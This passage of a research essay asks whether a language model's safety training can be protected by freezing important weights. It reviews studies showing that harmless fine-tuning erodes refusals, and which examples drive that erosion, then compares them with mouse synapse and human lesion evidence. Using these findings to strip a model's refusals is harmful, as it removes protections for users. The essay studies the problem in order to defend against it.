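This result doesn't rule out a clear separation between harmful and harmless prompts, because the measure compares the spaces that activations occupy, not where the activations lie within them. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations of (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmful prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups vary mostly along the first axis and span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

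The paper's conclusion that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs" therefore goes further than this experiment supports. Taken literally, it also conflicts with the results of Wei and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on single attention heads and found that many separated harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal at a particular layer of a particular model. They mainly dispute the stronger idea that a stable subspace serves safety alone and survives fine-tuning.

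The evidence from weights against that idea is fairly strong, at least for the dominant directions of a weight difference, but it doesn't rule out a sparse mechanism. If training added the same amount to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it would change only 0.02% of the weights. Every direction of that change would be equally strong, so singular value decomposition would find none that stood out, but a list of the changed weights would identify the mechanism exactly. The study also doesn't rule out nonlinear structure, which it did not examine, or directions that a method finds from the model's responses to harmful prompts instead of from a weight difference.

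### Whether safety training makes a model sharper or flatter

A weight difference shows how far training moved the weights, but not how sensitive the behaviour is to further changes in them. Guo and colleagues measured that sensitivity in Llama-3.1-8B before extra refusal training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. For each block of weights, they computed a Fisher matrix from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. They took the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures sensitivity along the most sensitive direction, as the block's sharpness.

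The refusal training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. The harmless fine-tuning then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a parallel test on science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold. This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which the representation of harm stays intact but the late layers stop turning it into a refusal.

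Quick recovery also supports this account. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%. Even without retraining, making each answer start with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000. The apology result is weaker evidence, because a language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal regardless of how it represents harm. The ten examples could also have taught the model to refuse too readily. The paper reports general benchmark scores after recovery, but not how often the model refused harmless requests.

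The hundredfold flattening and the premise that Springer and colleagues build on, that alignment sits in sharply curved directions, can both be true. The premise can mean that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions or that it is high in absolute terms. Springer and colleagues' evidence is about concentration, while the flattening is a fall in absolute sensitivity. If a model's sensitivities along two directions fall from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, the model is a hundred times flatter, but its sensitivity is just as concentrated.

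Guo and colleagues measured the concentration in their own data before the extra refusal training, so it doesn't settle the matter. It was also modest by one of their measures, with an estimated 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science answers. Refusals are worded much alike, so they may produce similar gradients for reasons unrelated to safety. A fairer comparison would use harmless answers that all follow one template.

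The fall in sharpness may partly reflect the model's growing confidence, because the researchers measured it with empirical Fisher scores, which shrink with the square of the error. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% would lower the scores a hundredfold. The refusals also came from the same dataset the researchers used for training, where the model would be especially confident. Confidence alone can't explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened, so that contrast is probably more informative than the overall fall.

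Flatness gave little protection. The starting model, which Meta had already trained to refuse, went from 6.2% harmful answers to 75.4% after training on the 100 harmless examples. One of the two flatter versions ended higher than that and the other lower. This is a problem for EWC because its penalty would be about a hundred times weaker just after a developer had strengthened a model's refusals, unless the developer raised λ to compensate.

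### How many weights training changes

Some kinds of training leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely) or preference optimisation. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, whereas only 6% to 15% were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning.

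Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changed weights, and the changes spanned almost all the directions available in each matrix. A search for a few dominant directions would miss this kind of pattern.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. With preference optimisation, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from the original run, and the model did slightly better on reasoning tests. Training only the changed weights was therefore enough to learn the task, though the model still relied on what the frozen weights already did. The tests covered logic and maths, not refusal or any other proxy for values.

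How sparse the changes look depends on rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are about 0.000008 apart, so this test would miss a change of one step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected for this and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning did.

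A weight that looks unchanged after training may still have received updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but rounding hides about 99% of the resulting updates. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would need about 26 steps in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

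This matters less for the finished model if the developer releases the rounded weights, because any difference in behaviour then has to come from weights whose rounded values changed. That narrows the search, but 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is still 400 million weights, and many of them may have changed without affecting the behaviour of interest.

Different training runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and found that the changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60 in one layer, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports, however, that reinforcement learning runs don't share directions of change as supervised runs do. These findings are compatible. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1 and −1,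 both runs change the same weights but in perpendicular directions. A developer could perhaps predict which weights training will change without knowing how it will change them.

Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mostly leaves unchanged the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. Training only small weights outside those directions closely tracked ordinary training, while training only the weights in the strongest directions did worst. They trained their models on maths and code, so this may not apply to safety training. If it does, SNIP and Wanda could miss many of the weights that safety training changed, because both tend to score large weights higher.

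Researchers also disagree about how the effects of training are distributed across layers. *Sparsity Curse* finds most updates in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, studied activations and reports a much narrower location. Using 80 pairs of better and worse answers, he copied activations one layer at a time from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the pretrained version, then measured how strongly the model preferred the better answers. The effect centred on layer 8 (the layers are numbered 0 to 15).

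This is weak evidence that the effects of preference training are stored in layer 8's weights, because the copied activations also depend on earlier layers. Puzzlingly, Chaudhury also reports that late layers had little effect. Copying the final layer's activations should nearly reproduce the tuned model's preferences. If it changed little, the two models barely differed on these pairs, and the much larger effect at layer 8 can't simply come from transferring what tuning added. It may come partly from a mismatch between the two networks. Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models and a small sample can't establish a general rule.

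### Tracing drift to single training examples

If fine-tuning moves a model towards dangerous weights, some training examples may contribute more than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences. They subtracted the starting weights from each copy's weights to get a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked its movement along both directions.

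The model moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. During most of this movement, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even as the movement slowed, so a developer watching only the score would have had little warning.

Wang and colleagues use the same directions to score individual examples. They calculate the update that one training step on an example would cause, then subtract the update's alignment with the safety direction from its alignment with the danger direction. They report that the scores also predict risk for other model sizes and architectures.

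The name "danger direction" may be too strong. Training on harmful answers also teaches a model to follow instructions in a certain format, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and maths updates overlap strongly. Harmless fine-tuning could therefore move a model along this direction because of what it shares with harmful training. Movement along the safety direction may be near zero because that direction came from preference optimisation, a different kind of training. A third direction, from an unrelated harmless dataset, would be a useful control.

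Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that a simpler property, the size of an example's gradient, predicts much of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 harmless ones. The examples with the largest gradients raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, a random selection raised it to 12.7%, and examples with moderate gradients raised it to 5.8%. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

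Bach and colleagues suspected that the large gradients were undoing alignment, so they compared them with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. To get a readable signal, they looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each group of parameters. In the final layer, the gradients of high-gradient examples pointed slightly more in that direction than those of other examples (0.119 against 0.104 for one set of Qwen's attention weights), but in the middle layers they did not. So reversing alignment's largest changes seems to account for little of the damage. Bach and colleagues describe the high-gradient examples as mostly questions with very short answers, which differ sharply from the model's usual style.

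Selecting fine-tuning examples is also only a partial defence. Guo and colleagues started with a model that gave 0% harmful answers after training on 256 refusal examples, then fine-tuned it on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The rate of harmful answers rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% when the 100 examples were chosen at random.

### Moved weights and necessary weights

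Weight differences can mislead even when researchers measure them perfectly, because safety training builds on abilities the network already has. Suppose a model refuses when the product hcx is above 0.5, where x is 1 for a harmful request. Pretraining produces the weight h, which detects harm. Safety training creates the weight c, which connects that detection to refusal, and also raises a third weight, d, which makes the model's answers more polite.

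| Weight | Before → after safety training | hcx if reset to its old value | hcx if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (recognises harm) | 1 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c (connects harm to refusal) | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d (politeness) | 0 → 3 | 1 | 1 |

The largest change is in d, so a search for the main directions of the difference would rank d first, even though it has nothing to do with refusal. Safety training did not change h, so h does not appear in the difference, although refusal depends on h as much as on c and is equally sensitive to small changes in either. Protecting the weights that safety training moved would therefore protect c and d, but later training could still end refusals by reducing h.

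Resetting a weight to its pretrained value tests whether a behaviour depends on how safety training changed that weight, while deleting the weight tests whether the behaviour depends on it at all. Researchers could run both tests on a real model by resetting groups of changed weights, deleting similarly sized groups of unchanged weights, and measuring refusal and general ability each time. If deleting unchanged weights also removed refusals while largely preserving general ability, a developer would need to protect parts of the network that safety training never changed.

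## What brains show about stored dispositions

EWC is a fair imitation of the brain only if a skill depends on particular synapses (the connections between neurons) and those synapses last while the animal learns other things. Experiments on mice support the first condition quite well for one motor skill and the second less well. The evidence about human values comes mostly from brain injuries, which destroy far too much tissue to show whether particular synapses matter.

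### Synapses that outlast new learning

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the branches that receive a neuron's signals. A spine tends to grow when its synapse strengthens and shrink when the synapse weakens, so researchers can follow some of these changes in living animals with a microscope. In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) trained mice for two days to stay on a rotating rod that speeds up, and imaged the same stretches of motor cortex before and after. Training added new spines equal to about 5% to 7% of the total. Running a similar distance on a slow rod had no such effect, and the training didn't add spines in the area that handles whisker sensation.

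More than 75% of the new spines were gone two weeks later, and of 42 that the researchers followed for three months, 2 remained. Still, the new spines that lasted seemed to matter for performance. The share that formed in the first two days and survived to day 7 closely tracked how well a mouse performed that day (r = 0.93), while the total number of new spines by then did not (r = −0.13).

The word "lifelong" in the title depends on extrapolation. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to their data and estimated that about 0.8% of new spines last more than six years on average, twice as long as a mouse lives. In their data, 2 of 42 spines survived three months, so the true three-month survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 16%.

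Learning also removed spines. The share of existing spines that a mouse lost during the week of training tracked its performance as closely as the surviving new spines did (r = 0.94). Part of what the mouse learned may consist of connections it no longer has. A method that marks only existing synapses could not protect these missing connections, but EWC could in principle protect their equivalent in a network, because a weight of zero can still have a high Fisher score.

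Yang and colleagues also trained some mice for a week at the age of one month and tested them again at four months. The mice could still do the task, although about 30% of the spines present during training had gone. The lost spines may have played no part in the skill, or the skill may tolerate losing some of the spines it depends on. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knew which spines the skill depended on.

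### Erasing a skill by shrinking its synapses

Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, found a way to test whether a skill depends on particular spines. They built a protein that gathers in spines that have recently formed or grown, and shrinks them under blue light. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) explains why the protein gathers there. An active neuron produces messenger RNA for the protein, the RNA travels to the parts of the neuron that are receiving signals, and growing spines trap the finished protein much better than small, stable ones do.

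The researchers trained mice on the rod and then shone blue light on the motor cortex. The mice lost much of their improvement, and those that had improved the most lost the most. Light had no such effect on trained mice without the protein. The researchers also shrank spines that had grown in the same region while mice learned a different motor task, and the mice kept their rod skill. This is a stricter control than deleting random weights from a language model, because the comparison spines had also strengthened recently.

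The labelled spines were fairly sparse. Hoshiba and colleagues reported that about 16% of neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex had changes in about 15% of their spines. In a deeper layer, 23% of neurons had changes in about 5% of their spines. If the other neurons changed very little, learning altered roughly 2.4% of all spines in the upper layers and 1.1% in the deeper one. A summary from the University of North Carolina, where some of the researchers worked, gives a figure of about 100 labelled spines per affected neuron.

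When the mice relearned the task after the erasure, many of the same spines grew back, whereas Lo and colleagues found that deleted concepts in language models returned in other neurons. This difference may be less interesting than it looks, since the light could shrink a spine without removing it, and new training could then use it again.

The label picks out synapses by their recent history, so among the importance scores it most resembles synaptic intelligence. Unlike that score, it records only that a spine grew, not whether the growth improved performance. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill immediately after training and one day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues' explanation is that by the second day the label was marking spines that had grown spontaneously instead of those tied to the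 skill.

The label also misses synapses that the skill uses but training didn't strengthen, much as a weight difference misses whatever pretraining had already supplied. The experiment tested a skill at most a few days old. Some forelimb movements that at first depend on a rodent's motor cortex stop depending on it after long training, so the synapses that matter in the first week might not be the ones that matter a month later.

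Staying on a rod is very different from holding a value, but another experiment used the same technique to study behaviour that is a little closer to one. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes how Moda-Sava and colleagues studied mice whose behaviour had changed under chronic stress. Ketamine restored lost spines in the prefrontal cortex, and the animals' behaviour recovered. When the researchers eliminated the restored spines with light, the recovery didn't last. However, the mice did not need those spines for the recovery to begin, so something else must have started it.

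### Memories without strengthened synapses

The psychologist Karl Lashley looked for memories in the brain by training rats to run mazes and then removing pieces of their cortex. He found that the amount he removed mattered more than the location. Hoshiba and colleagues cite his 1950 paper for the view, now widely accepted, that long-term memories aren't stored in one small region.

This is compatible with the erasure experiment. Suppose a memory depends on 1,000 synapses scattered evenly over ten areas of cortex. Removing any one area destroys 100 of them, and removing any three destroys 300. Lesion experiments would make the memory seem to be stored everywhere, although it uses only a tiny fraction of the brain's synapses. The weights behind harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' study were also few but widely spread.

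An experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2015), which Hoshiba and colleagues also describe, poses a bigger problem for the idea that a memory is a set of strengthened synapses. The researchers studied engram cells, neurons that are active when a memory forms and can bring it back when reactivated. They shocked mice in a particular box, and the cells active at the time in one part of the hippocampus began to make a light-sensitive protein. Immediately afterwards, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production and so prevents synapses from staying strengthened.

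A day later, the treated mice froze much less in the box than untreated mice. Their engram cells had neither stronger synapses nor more spines than neighbouring cells. Yet when the researchers activated the engram cells with light in a different box, both groups froze about equally. The following day, the treated mice again behaved in the original box as if they had largely forgotten the shock. A score based on strengthening would not have marked anything in these animals for protection, although at least part of the memory was still there.

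Ryan's group suggested that strengthening mainly helps ordinary cues reach the right cells, and that the memory itself may lie in which cells connect to which. Engram cells in successive regions had stayed preferentially connected despite the drug. One reason for caution is that the researchers used light to switch on exactly the cells they had labelled during training, so the label supplied information that the mouse could no longer access by itself.

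Other researchers have disputed both Ryan's explanation and the result. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree that the problem is retrieval but argue that missing structural changes in the synapses don't cause it. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, a 2026 study, reports that anisomycin combined with a second drug impaired both natural recall and recall by direct activation. The same group had earlier abolished recall by direct activation by blocking protein production for six hours. Ryan's result may therefore depend on an incomplete block that left some necessary changes in place.

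These findings are consistent with memory being stored in synapses. *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection that includes an essay by Ryan's group, describes a "clear consensus" that specific assemblies of synapses store memories. Researchers disagree about which property of the synapses stores them. The distinction between strength and connectivity mostly disappears in a language model, because every input to a layer's weight matrix already connects to every output, and a missing connection is a weight of zero.

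### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Even if researchers find the right cells today, those cells may respond to something different next month. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that already ran a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes how individual neurons in that study gradually shifted the places in the maze to which they responded best. A decoder that read the mouse's position from one day's activity became less and less accurate on later days. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, have since followed more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days of maze running.

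Drift would be a problem for importance scores. In an invented example, a behaviour depends on w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the activities of two neurons and both weights are 1. The activities are 1 and 0 at first and 0 and 1 a month later, so the total is 1 both times. Fisher scores from the first day would be 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so a developer would freeze w₁ and let new learning change w₂, say to −1. The total would stay at 1 until the activities drifted, then become −1, reversing the behaviour.

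Some of the drift that researchers measure may come from changes in an animal's state or behaviour between sessions rather than changes in the neural code. Sadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, point out that arousal and movement strongly affect neural activity even when the stimulus is the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* makes a related argument about how animals take in what they see. *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a 2024 review, also lists studies that did find stable groups of neurons.

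To the extent that drift is real, the brain must have some way to cope with it. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, some of the researchers behind the original finding discuss the possibility that activity drifts mostly in directions that the rest of the brain ignores. This is the same idea as a null space in continual learning, and it would protect a behaviour without keeping any one neuron fixed. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, propose that the receiving regions adjust instead. In recordings from parietal and visual cortex, they found that the drift didn't look like a steady accumulation of small random steps. Abrupt jumps in a few cells at a time would be easier to track, because most of the population would stay reliable while the readout corrected for the rest.

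A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, so its response to a given prompt doesn't drift. The comparison with brains applies only while a developer trains the model further. *RefusalGuard* found that the directions associated with refusal shift during such training.

### What injuries show about moral behaviour

Experimenters can't label and erase synapses in people, so the evidence on human values comes from injuries. Much of it concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered injuries to this area in early childhood. According to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, both lacked empathy and behaved amorally.

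Damage in adulthood seems to have a different effect. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* reviews people with injuries to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial area. They may behave inappropriately while still knowing the social norms they break. They also find it hard to change their behaviour when a choice stops bringing rewards, even though they understand the rules of the task. This suggests that the region helps people apply what they know. If it also helps children learn moral behaviour, early damage would do more harm than late damage, and the norms could be stored somewhere else. With only two cases of early damage, though, this is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

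Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied moral judgement in six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. These patients endorsed the harmful act more often than comparison groups did in dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save several others. However, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with such damage typically answer normally unless the dilemma involves personally causing someone serious injury.

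*The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the same patients refused unfair offers more often than other people in the ultimatum game, where one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Because refusing lost them money, this is evidence against the idea that the injury removed an aversion to harming people and left a colder calculation of benefits. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, whereas the game involved real money, so the two tests may measure different things.

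Damage to the hippocampus, which most people associate with memory, changes moral judgement too. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage to both hippocampi were less likely than comparison participants to approve of harming one person to save others. If injuries that alter moral judgement revealed where values are stored, this result would place them in the hippocampus. More likely, people imagine the scene before they judge it, and damage to any of several abilities can change their judgement.

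Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases in which people began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The lesions were in different places, so the researchers looked up each location on a map of which regions are active together in healthy people. The lesions connected to a common network, which overlapped with regions involved in moral decisions.

The common network is less well defined than this suggests. *The origins of evil* mapped the same 17 lesions using brain activity during tasks instead of at rest, and the maps for different lesions overlapped by 29.4% at most. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) found two distinct networks among people who became aggressive after an injury. Of the 30 people with reported criminal behaviour, 25 had injuries linked to the network centred on the ventromedial area, but so did 22 people with no reported criminal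 behaviour. Everyone in the sample had become aggressive, so the study can't show how often such an injury leads to aggression or criminal behaviour.

Even a large and consistent set of cases could not show that a value is stored in the damaged region. A lesion destroys millions of synapses at once and can cut fibres that only pass through the region. The lost tissue might have stored the value, but it might equally have helped the person notice that someone was in distress, imagine the consequences or hold back an impulse. Any of these losses would change how the person treats others. The bottleneck weight g in the earlier example is ambiguous in the same way, but a researcher can also examine the weights around it one by one.

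### From synapses to scored parameters

The mouse experiment, which had good controls, supports one assumption behind importance scores. A record of which connections changed during learning can identify a small set that a particular behaviour needs and that a different behaviour in the same region can do without.

These experiments provide much less evidence about protection, because none of them held the enlarged spines at their new size while a mouse learned something that conflicted with the old skill, which would be the counterpart of freezing weights. Old skills in mice may also survive because new learning happens mostly elsewhere, rather than because old synapses are stiff. Training changed spines in only a minority of neurons, and more than half of the spines that grew during the second motor task had not grown during the first. In fine-tuning, by contrast, nearly every weight can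 receive a gradient at every step. EWC would then be imitating the stability of old synapses without the sparse learning that helps to produce it.

Developers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because anyone with a copy of a model can reset any group of weights and run the same training again. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* points out that the light can shrink a spine but can't restore it. The experiments that would distinguish rerouting from poor identification are therefore feasible in a language model but mostly infeasible in a mouse.

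No experiment has identified the synapses that store a human value, or shown that a value depends on a set of synapses small enough to protect. The closest biological precedent for protecting a model's values through selected weights involves a recently learned balancing skill in mice.
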